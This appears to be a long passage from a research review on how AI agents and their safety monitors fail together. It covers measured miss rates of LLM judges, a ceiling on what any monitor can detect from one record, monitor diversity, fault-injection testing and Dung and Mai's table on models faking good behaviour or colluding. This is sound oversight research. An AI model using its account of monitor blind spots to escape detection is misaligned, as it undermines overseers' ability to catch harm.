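*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two periods of degraded quality. The first, from 5 August to 4 September, affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and grew worse in its last week. The second, from 26 August to 5 September, affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic later updated its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), to say that the second fault had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

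A developer who used Sonnet 4 as an agent and Haiku 3.5 as its monitor would therefore have had two different models with the same fault. How often the fault degraded both at once would depend on how the affected requests were distributed. If it hit 1% of requests at random, it would affect both an agent's action and the monitor's check of that action about once in 10,000 times. If it hit every request from 1% of customers, it would affect both about once in 100 times. A report that "1% of requests" were degraded could describe either pattern.

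The faults Anthropic described show that one supplier's infrastructure can lower the quality of several models for weeks while every request still gets an answer. A fail-closed rule would not help, because the monitor would still return a verdict, though a less reliable one. Anthropic does not report that these faults caused a monitor to miss anything.

The case is also a reason to be careful about blaming load. Users had suspected that the company was saving computing power at busy times. In the post-mortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company states that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the faults alone were responsible. If that is right, heavy traffic may delay a Claude monitor's verdict but shouldn't make it worse.

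### An ordering agent and its built-in judge

Unlike these incident reports, which describe infrastructure failures, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) counts how often a monitor missed an agent's mistakes. The agent takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands in South-East Asia. It was in commercial use, but a program played the customer in the conversations studied. A language-model judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. People then read the full transcripts and recorded the problems they found.

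In one batch, the reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. These results are close to conditional miss rates because the mistakes were the agent's own, not planted. The samples are small, so for the batch with two caught out of nine, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%.

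The judge did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worse when it had to compare several turns, for example to notice that the agent had added an item the customer hadn't ordered to the basket. It caught almost none of the problems that depended on the whole conversation. In one test, the customer asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine and then said to confirm the order. To assess the agent's response, the judge had to work out which earlier proposal the customer meant.

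Much of this failure came from the judge's scoring form. Context length is a less likely cause, because the conversations had only five to nine customer turns. The form had three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the basket or with confirming an order. The form had no category for such problems, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice.

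The gate then ignored all the scores and blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a failure of routing and wiring rather than of perception.

A stronger model in the judge's place would have written better notes, but the gate still wouldn't have used them. Connecting the notes to the gate would help, but the gate would then have stopped 57% of the conversations. Nobody has measured how many of those stops would have been mistaken, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 125 notes were correct.

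Human reviewers make mistakes too. In another batch, the reviewers first raised 147 suspected problems. A second check, in which a sceptic tried to refute each one, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. A company that relied only on the first reading would have overestimated how many defects there were, and therefore how many its judge had missed.

### Failures that are close in time

Failures can also happen close together without sharing a cause. Anthropic's three faults all lowered quality within the same few weeks of 2025, but The Decoder describes them as independent. Someone who saw only the users' complaints might well have looked for a single cause.

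Clusters like this can easily occur by chance. Suppose 100 large organisations each have one newsworthy outage a year, at independent, random times. In about nine years out of ten, at least one week will contain five or more outages.

The outages may not have been independent, however. If many of the organisations were hurrying to install security patches, the haste could have made outages more likely at each of them in the same month, even without a single event connecting the outages. To test this, an investigator would have to compare organisations that installed the patches with similar ones that didn't, including organisations that had no outage.

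### What the records leave out

Records from AI monitors need the same comparison. Suppose a company has records of 20 incidents in which its agent did harm and the monitor missed it, and 15 of them happened in long sessions. If long sessions make up 10% of all sessions, the rate of joint failure is 27 times as high in long sessions as in short ones. If they make up 75%, the two rates are equal. The incident reports would be identical in both cases, so the company needs a count of all sessions, including the uneventful ones, to know which case applies.

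Calculating a conditional miss rate also requires counting the times the agent misbehaved and the monitor caught it. Companies may not record these as incidents, because no harm resulted. The nuclear database avoids this problem by including single failures. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it has four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures, and both counts are needed to estimate beta.

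Common-cause events at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Common causes also became a smaller share of failures, as the average beta for a pair halved from 4% in data from 1991 to 2005 to 2% in data from 1997 to 2015. The raw count alone could not show this, because it would also fall if equipment of every kind failed less often.

Incident records also depend on somebody noticing. By definition, the monitor doesn't flag a joint failure, so it enters the record only if a user, a colleague or an auditor finds the harm. Statisticians can correct a count of flagged cases for a monitor's known errors:

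True rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge flags 4% of conversations, misses 78% of the bad ones and never raises a false alarm, the true rate of bad conversations is 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18%. This correction needs a miss rate from an independent source, such as the human review of the ordering agent. It also can't be used if the judge misses every bad conversation and raises no false alarms, because it becomes zero divided by zero, and the judge would flag nothing whether the agent was perfect or terrible.

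A record with no joint failures is hard to interpret even when every failure has been counted. From 2006 to 2020, the nuclear database recorded about 32 independent failures in which a motor-driven pump stopped within an hour of starting, and no common-cause failures of that kind. Those figures alone are compatible with a beta of up to about 9%. Ma and Kvarfordt narrowed the estimate to 0.8%, with an upper limit of about 3%, by combining the figures with earlier data from many other components. But Ma and colleagues warn that such estimates are getting harder to make as events become rarer.

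Developers of AI monitors have no comparable history. If a company recorded 30 cases in which its agent misbehaved and the monitor caught all 30, the conditional miss rate could still be almost 10%. And if most of those cases came from quiet periods, they would show very little about the rate under heavy load.

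## Designing oversight whose layers fail separately

Reactor designers also have to guard against joint failures whose frequency they can't estimate from records. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers of digital control systems, accepts that traditional analysis can't predict how often hidden design defects will disable several safeguards together, and focuses instead on preventing such failures and limiting their effects. Engineers usually rely on separation, diversity, simplicity, a safe response to a lost signal, and staggered maintenance, each of which has a counterpart in AI oversight.

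### Separate resources

Separation stops one event from reaching two safeguards. Under the NRC guidance, this takes more than distance between cables. Diverse parts of a control system also shouldn't share a power supply, memory or communications module if losing it could defeat the safety function. They shouldn't share maintenance tools whose failure could affect both, either.

An agent and its monitor often share a supplier's servers, a login service and the software that assembles their prompts. A developer could host the monitor elsewhere, with its own credentials, and send the stop command by a route that avoids the agent's servers. OpenAI's engineers lacked such a route during the December 2024 outage.

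Reserved capacity protects the monitor from busy periods. The monitor in the earlier queueing example could complete 100 checks per second, and 47% of its checks overran their time limit at 95 requests per second. By the same formula, it would need capacity for about 126 checks per second to reduce that share to 1%. If traffic averaged 80 requests per second, more than a third of that capacity would be idle.

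No published experiment appears to measure how much reserved capacity reduces joint failures, so the argument for it relies on queueing theory and past outages. Hosting the monitor with another supplier adds delay and gives a second company access to confidential transcripts. Separating the systems doesn't help with long transcripts or ambiguous policies, because both systems still receive them.

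### A monitor from another developer

Diversity means using different technologies or methods, so that two safeguards are unlikely to contain the same hidden defect. The NRC guidance warns that diverse safeguards must also be independent, because two different designs can still fail together if they rely on the same part.

For AI, the obvious step is to buy the monitor from a different developer than the system it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for using AI models to build and check software, requires different models for building and checking but claims only partial protection from this. No matter how many models check a program, they all judge it against the same specification, which they didn't write.

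*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) makes a stronger case against spending resources on diversity. Jha had 24 open models from nine lineages look for faults planted in short programs. Each monitor's score measured how well it ranked faulty programs above sound ones while flagging at most 10% of the sound ones. Random ranking would score 0.05, and the monitors scored between 0.03 and 0.80.

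Jha then paired each monitor with partners of similar skill, some from its own lineage and some from others. Partners from other lineages changed the pair's score by −0.008, which is indistinguishable from chance. No method of choosing a panel of monitors for low correlation beat the single best monitor on new data.

Across all 276 pairs of monitors, agreement barely correlated (0.05) with how much a pair improved on its better member. Part of the explanation is that monitors can agree either because they recognise the same faults or because they make the same mistakes. Skilled monitors agree more because they find more of the real faults, while weak ones disagree largely because they make different mistakes. A developer who picks the least correlated monitors may therefore end up with the worst ones.

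In an earlier experiment by Koran and colleagues, which Jha summarises, about 95% of the varied groups of five monitors did better than one call to a stronger model at roughly the same cost. This seems to favour diversity, but it doesn't support buying from several developers, because all the monitors came from one base model and differed only in their instructions and extra training. The two experiments also used different baselines, as Koran and colleagues compared their groups with a stronger model, while Jha compared each group with its own best member.

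Jha's findings on lineage depend on which monitors are in the pool. With 22 monitors, those from the same lineage agreed significantly more than others did, but the difference was no longer significant when Jha added two more. The experiment also compared monitors only with one another, so it didn't test whether a monitor misses more misbehaviour when the agent comes from its own lineage. That possibility is the main reason to choose a monitor from a different developer.

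### Why different models aren't enough if they read the same record

Suppose a company's assistant tells a customer which delivery address it has on file. If the address belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but the conversation may look the same as if the address were right. Any monitor that reads only this conversation lacks the evidence to detect the leak, no matter who built the monitor.

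In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu proves a limit on what any monitor can achieve from one record:

Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violating records that a monitor blocks and the share of clean records that it approves, so guessing scores 50%. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records from clean and violating runs differ. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible records, between the probability that a clean run produces a record in the set and the probability that a violating run does. TV is 0 if both kinds of run produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

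Every monitor approves some set of records. The monitor's balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between that set's probability in clean runs and its probability in violating runs. By definition, that difference can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of records, so balanced accuracy can't exceed one half plus half of TV.

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 60%. The monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate must add up to at least 80%, so a monitor that stops only 5% of clean runs will miss at least 75% of violations. A panel of monitors from five developers has the same ceiling if they all read the same record, because their combined verdict depends only on that record. When the record plainly shows the harm, as with a command that deletes a protected branch, TV may be close to 1 and the limit matters much less.

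Xu also tested a way around the limit, using up to nine language models as monitors. In each conversation, an assistant stated a personal detail that was randomly chosen to be either the customer's own or somebody else's, so a monitor couldn't tell which from a single record. Running the same request again with another customer's data changed could reveal the difference, because the answer shouldn't depend on that data. Under the comparison rule, the monitor was supposed to block the answer if the two runs gave different values.

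| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value on file | 68.2% | 100% |

When the monitors imagined the second run, they performed at chance. The value they imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. They usually repeated the value they were shown.

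Actually running the work a second time roughly doubles its cost, and a destructive action would need a safe copy of the environment. The developer also has to decide what to compare, because a model words its answers differently each time. Comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Looking for any difference caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations.

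The remedy worked less consistently on a second problem, detecting whether a model changes its verdict to suit the user's opinion. Average balanced accuracy was 83.9%, but individual models scored from 50% to 100%. Xu's monitors included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may apply the comparison rule more reliably, but even they can't exceed the ceiling for a single record.

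A second source of evidence can help in the same way as a second run. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that requiring approvals to be based on two independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the coding agent, a second source might be the repository server's log, provided the agent can't write to it.

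### A fixed rule beside a learned judge

Simple safeguards are easier to test completely. The NRC guidance lets a designer rule out a joint failure by testing alone, but the tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between modes. A fixed rule that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a command and keeps no memory of earlier commands has about a million possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly. A language model that reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is far too many to test.

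Simple checks can also beat learned judges at narrow tasks. In another of Xu's tests, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared each value with a list of valid ones scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 61%. Adding a sentence telling the models to check for this problem raised the average of seven of them from 59% to 84%. Much of their weakness therefore came from not looking for the problem, which a fixed rule checks for every time.

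Someone has to keep such a list current, and the rule catches only the harms its author anticipated. For a narrow enough property, the rule might come close to the perfect channel that Littlewood and Rushby describe. Everything else still needs a learned judge, but the judge shouldn't be able to override the fixed rule, because a long transcript that confused the judge could then defeat both.

### When the monitor goes silent

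One measure in the NRC guidance for a lost signal is a watchdog timer that doesn't depend on the control system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state. An AI system could have a similar gate outside both the agent and monitor models. The gate would let risky commands run only after a fresh approval and would pause the agent if the monitor stopped responding.

In the queueing example, holding every unchecked action created enough work for about 450 reviewers. If the gate held only irreversible actions, and these made up 2% of the total, about nine reviewers could keep up. The other 98% would go ahead unchecked whenever the monitor was late, so the system would need a reliable way to tell which actions were irreversible.

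Stopping isn't always safe, as the shutdown of both inertial units on Ariane 5 showed. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished.

A watchdog also can't detect when a monitor responds on time but gives bad answers. That is one reason to add periodic checks of each part, which the NRC's criteria for diverse systems include.

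### Updating the model and its monitor at different times

Industrial plants often service duplicate equipment on different days, so that one crew's mistake doesn't disable both before anyone notices. For the same reason, a developer might avoid updating an agent and its monitor together. If a new release handles long transcripts badly and both systems adopt it on the same day, both will get worse at once. Updating the agent first gives the developer a chance to find the problem while the old monitor is still in place.

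But an old monitor may work poorly with the new agent, as happened in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore calls for measuring independence again after every model update. A cautious developer would update the agent, test it with the old monitor, and only then change the monitor.

Staggering updates would make each release take longer, and the developer would need the supplier to keep old versions available. Running the old and new monitors side by side would ease the transition, but the developer would have to pay for both. Staggering also works poorly for probes, which may need retraining as soon as the agent changes. No published experiment appears to compare staggered updates with simultaneous ones.

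### False alarms from extra layers

Every monitor that can block an action will also block some harmless ones. The agent in the long-transcript example attempts an average of 14.5 harmful commands in 1,000, and its monitor catches 76% of them. Suppose a second monitor catches half of the remainder and a third catches a quarter of what is then left. If each one wrongly stops 2% of the harmless commands that reach it, the results are:

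| Monitor added | Harmful commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | False alarms per harmful command stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.0 | 19.7 | 2 |
| Second | 1.7 | 19.3 | 11 |
| Third | 0.4 | 18.9 | 44 |

The third monitor adds almost as many false alarms as the first but stops very little extra harm. If people review the blocked commands, adding it might reduce safety, because Anthropic's testers became much worse at spotting dangerous requests after seeing many harmless ones. There would be fewer false alarms in total if the monitors raised them on the same commands.

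Nuclear engineers call an unnecessary safety action a spurious operation and treat it as a hazard in its own right. According to the NRC guidance, if an emergency cooling system starts only partly but indicates that it has started fully, operators may need longer to correct the problem than if it had never started. A monitor could cause similar trouble if it blocks the third of five linked changes to a program and the agent still reports that the work is finished.

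### Shared weaknesses in how developers train models

The agent's own good conduct is a layer of protection too, and developers can use several training techniques to strengthen it. Dung and Mai asked which conditions would undermine seven techniques, some in wide use and others only proposals:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings, and AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
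- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker models, and developers then train a stronger model on the combined result.

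"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to failure under that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
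| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good conduct in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

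The three techniques that take the fewest resources to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the standard training process that all three use, and conclude that depending on them alone is highly risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but take the most resources. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because only the last condition undermines both, though it isn't yet clear whether debate works in practice or can fit into ordinary training.

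These are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible. Two techniques with the same "yes" could still fail on different occasions, so the table can't be used to calculate the probability that both fail together. Counting the entries also treats every condition as equally likely and serious.

Some entries in the table conflict with the paper's text. The text describes iterated amplification as potentially prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a weakness. Based on the text, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two. The text also describes capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI, whereas the table leaves this unclear.

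### What current standards require

In 2023, the NRC's commissioners revised the four-point US policy on joint failures in digital reactor controls. An applicant must assess the plant's layers of defence and their diversity, in proportion to the risk. It must analyse each joint failure its engineers can postulate. It must then show either that it can reasonably prevent or limit each failure, or that the failure adds no significant risk. If it can show neither, it must provide a diverse backup and document why the same cause is unlikely to disable the backup.

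The fourth point requires the control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe. For a coding agent, the equivalent would let a person see what the agent is doing and stop it without relying on the agent's or the monitor's software.

The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes a related regulatory requirement that the design and development of a safety system address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat its function. The proposal does not prescribe a method.

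Outside the nuclear industry, IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition of Part 2, which sets the system requirements, in 2010. Voting on a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the summary of changes from the IEC (2026) includes requirements on common-cause failures in an annex. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The standard would rarely cover a coding agent, though it might cover an AI system that controls industrial machinery.

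The main international document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers guidance. It covers AI inside safety functions, as well as conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification's scope includes using non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe. A fixed rule beside a learned agent is one such arrangement. The specification is still in development, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, in April 2026.

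## Testing a model and its monitor together

A developer who follows these standards still has to measure how often a particular agent and monitor fail together, because this can't be calculated from their separate test scores. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two triage agents handled the same 82,332 cases. One was wrong on 19.3% of them and the other on 19.7%, so both could have been wrong on anywhere from 0% to 19.3% of the cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3.8%, but the actual figure was 13.4%.

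Only a case-by-case comparison could reveal that figure, and the usual separate tests of an agent and its monitor have no cases in common.

### One set of runs for both

In a joint test, the agent works in a sandbox, a closed copy of its normal environment, and the monitor receives the same input it would receive in deployment. If the monitor flags something, the tester records the flag but lets the run continue, because stopping it would hide what the agent would do next. Afterwards, someone checks whether the agent misbehaved, preferably by comparing the repository or database with the state it should be in. Another language model could do this check more cheaply, but if it had the monitor's blind spots, it would miss the same misbehavior and the joint failures would not be counted.

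The tester also needs a rule for scoring missing verdicts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) counts them as errors on both faulty and sound runs, and the test software in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) records a checker's timeout as a failure. A joint test is more informative if it treats missing verdicts as the live system does, counting one on a bad action as a miss only if the live system would let the action proceed without a verdict.

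The tester repeats this at several levels of each stressor. The results below are invented for illustration. For each transcript length, they assume 2,000 runs plus 1,000 bad actions that the tester planted.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| Runs in which the agent misbehaved | 20 (1%) | 40 (2%) | 160 (8%) | 1.6% |
| Of those, runs the monitor missed | 2 (10%) | 8 (20%) | 96 (60%) | 26% |
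| Planted actions the monitor missed | 5% | 15% | 50% | 9.8% |
| Harmless runs the monitor flagged | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Joint failures, share of all runs | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.41% |

Multiplying the agent's 1.6% failure rate by the monitor's 9.8% miss rate on planted actions predicts joint failure in 0.16% of runs. Multiplying the two rates at each transcript length and then averaging gives 0.31%, so the covariance across lengths contributes 0.15 percentage points. The remaining 0.10 points arise because, at a given length, the monitor misses more of the agent's own bad actions than of the planted ones. A developer could reduce the covariance by using shorter transcripts or a monitor that is more accurate on long ones. A different kind of monitor is more promising for reducing the remaining 0.10 points, which neither of those changes would affect much.

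The test deliberately oversamples long transcripts, which make up a third of its runs but only 5% of real use. If the 6,000 runs had followed the real mix, only 300 would have been long, and the agent would have misbehaved in about 24 of them.

### Nine combinations instead of 81

Stressors can also act together. Context length, data shift, load and the monitor's lineage, at three levels each, make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 combinations. At 2,000 runs per combination, the test would need 162,000 runs. A much smaller design includes every pair of levels:

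| | Transcript | Data | Load | Monitor's lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Familiar | Low | Agent's own model |
| 2 | Short | Mixed | Medium | Same developer |
| 3 | Short | Unfamiliar | High | Other developer |
| 4 | Medium | Familiar | Medium | Other developer |
| 5 | Medium | Mixed | High | Agent's own model |
| 6 | Medium | Unfamiliar | Low | Same developer |
| 7 | Long | Familiar | High | Same developer |
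| 8 | Long | Mixed | Low | Other developer |
| 9 | Long | Unfamiliar | Medium | Agent's own model |

There are 54 possible pairs of levels, such as a long transcript with high load. Each combination contains six pairs, and the nine combinations together include every pair exactly once. Using only these nine reduces the test to 18,000 runs.

The nine combinations include only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and long transcripts, unfamiliar data and high load never occur together. If the monitor copes with any two of these but not all three, the test will miss the problem. It would be sensible to add the most worrying combination as a tenth.

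A bad result is also hard to explain. Combination 9 is the only one with both long transcripts and unfamiliar data, but it also has a medium load and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent. If joint failures are common there, the tester has to change one condition at a time to find out why.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* by running every combination of two model sizes, three agent frameworks and three test conditions. There were only 18 combinations. Running each one on 25 tasks, three times per task, took 1,350 runs and about 58 hours.

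Each stressor level also has to mean the same thing in every combination. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies faults at six intensities, each a probability per eligible step. At an intensity of 10%, a run with five such steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault, while a run with 40 has a more than 98% chance. A tester who set the load this way would increase it whenever runs got longer, and couldn't separate the effect of load from the effect of run length.

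### How many runs it takes

A test with no joint failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

Upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

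Which runs count as trials depends on the claim. After 3,000 ordinary runs without a joint failure, a developer can say that joint failures occur in at most one run in 1,000. But if the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, only about 30 of those runs contained misbehavior for the monitor to catch. To show that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 bad runs, the developer needs 3,000 bad runs without a miss, and so about 300,000 runs in all. Doing this for each of the nine combinations would take 2.7 million runs.

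Few current monitors could pass such a test, because a single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A more realistic aim is to measure a substantial miss rate reasonably precisely. If a monitor misses about 17% of bad actions, as Anthropic's did on real sessions, estimating that rate to within four percentage points takes about 340 bad runs, or 34,000 runs in total at the same rate of misbehaviour.

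Measuring a false alarm rate also takes a large sample. In an experiment with planted faults, one judge raised no alarms on 100 sound runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an upper limit of 3.6% for its false alarm rate, slightly above the 3% that 3/n gives, because the interval is two-sided. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's alarms would be justified at that rate.

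### Planted faults and their clean versions

A tester who plants 3,000 faults needs only a few thousand runs, rather than the 300,000 it would take for an agent to commit that many on its own. The tester also knows in advance which runs are faulty. But a high detection rate on planted faults can be misleading, as Mohammadi's experiment shows.

Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk and wrote a script that always handles requests correctly. A program then introduced one fault into a correct run, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. There were six types of fault, with 50 examples of each. One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply.

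Four of the six types left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type. It flagged the original, correct versions of those runs just as often, because what it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

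For those four types, the difference was zero. When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs, a difference of 1. A smaller Llama model had a detection rate of 99%, but it flagged 397 of all 400 runs and so did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

Subtracting the overall false alarm rate doesn't correct for this. The judge that saw only replies flagged 33% of clean runs on average, but it flagged 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds and none of the 50 runs in three other kinds of case. If the program planted a fault only in refunds, the judge would still seem to detect it easily. Each faulty run therefore needs its own clean version for comparison. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* follows the same principle with 13 families of planted faults. In one family, the faulty version lacks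 a successful tool call that the matched control retains.

Planting many copies of a fault provides less evidence than planting the same number of independent faults. In one of Mohammadi's fault types, the program added an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The judge that checked each step caught all eight faults that used one of those sentences, but only one of the 42 that used the other three. Those 50 faults are closer to four independent trials than to 50, and 3,000 faults from a few templates would not justify a bound of one in 1,000.

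### When real faults are harder to catch

The main objection to planted faults is that an agent's own faults may be different. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model run the support desk for 60 episodes. An automatic checker found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge, which was the same model, flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had planted.

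In the seven cases it missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing further and sent a reply that read as if the matter were settled. The program never produced this pattern.

This amounts to a small joint test, although Mohammadi presents it only as a description. The judge missed 54% of the 13 faulty episodes, compared with 12% of planted early stops, and joint failures occurred in 12% of all episodes. With so few faulty episodes, the judge's true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. The checker also could not detect two of the six fault types, so it may have overlooked other failures.

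*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a measure for such comparisons, the coincident-failure ratio:

Ratio = joint failure rate / (model's failure rate × monitor's miss rate on independently planted faults)

One proposed measure of whether a model and its monitor fail together is the monitor's miss rate on the model's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults planted from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two systems tend to fail together. To measure it, a tester assembles a probe set with both kinds of fault and matched faultless cases. The proposal calls for a separate ratio, with a confidence interval, for each class of fault, because a monitor may be independent of a model on memory errors but not on access rules.

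The illustrative results for transcript length suggest separating stressor levels as well. The ratio is 2.6 overall, but 2.0 for short transcripts, 1.3 for medium ones and 1.2 for long ones, so much of the overall figure comes from the stressor. Of the three groups, short transcripts have the highest ratio but by far the fewest joint failures, because the ratio measures dependence between failures rather than danger.

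A high ratio can also arise without a shared weakness. Mohammadi's figures give a ratio of about 4.5 for early stops. The judge may have overlooked the agent's mistakes because both were the same model, or because those mistakes were harder to spot than the planted ones.

Testing an agent and a monitor from lineage A alongside an agent and a monitor from lineage B could separate these explanations. Suppose monitor A misses 30% of agent A's faults and 20% of agent B's. Agent A's faults may just be harder to detect. But if monitor B misses 20% of agent A's faults and 30% of agent B's, difficulty can't explain both results, and shared lineage becomes the more likely cause.

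*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for a new measurement after every update, and the work required depends on whether the monitor or the agent changed. Testers can run a new monitor on saved transcripts from the old agent, but a new agent will make new mistakes, which they have to collect from scratch. The proposal also advises keeping the probe set confidential and replacing it regularly, because an adversary who knew its contents could prepare for it.

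The protocol remains untested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that a model and a monitor of the same origin will have a ratio above 1. It also predicts that human reviewers will have a higher ratio if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

### Causing delays and outages on purpose

Load is harder to test than length because a tester has to disturb a running system, a technique engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they use it because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

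Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into the tool calls of agents running on two open models. The faults included 30-second delays, calls that never returned, error messages and wrong results, in proportions taken from problem reports about real tools. Average task scores fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no more of its score than the smaller one. More than 90% of runs still finished. An agent that carries on with bad information needs a monitor more than one that stops. However, the experiment included no monitor, and it measured the quality of the work rather than harm. Only about a tenth of the injected faults were delays or hangs, so the experiment resembles a partial outage more than heavy traffic.

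*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run and repeats it with one tool response altered. Agents that failed these tests had usually used a wrong result confidently rather than crashed. The recorded original could serve as the clean run in a paired comparison.

Tests of monitors under load mostly measure speed. *BACGUARD* (2026) sent 300 simultaneous requests through a guard that refers about a tenth of them to a language model. Throughput fell from 232 requests per second to 42, and the referred requests typically took about two seconds. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) slowed much less, with a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads from five to 50 requests per second. Neither result includes a miss rate under load.

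*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) injects faults into the checker itself. In one condition, the checker's verdicts arrive two rounds late. In another, it accepts wrong results with a probability of 65%. The experimenters chose that rate, so it doesn't measure how often a strained checker errs.

No published experiment appears to overload an agent and its monitor together and count what the monitor misses, but the tools to run one exist. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay any model call or return an error as if the caller had exceeded its quota. A language-model monitor also relies on model calls, so the same software could in principle slow both systems.

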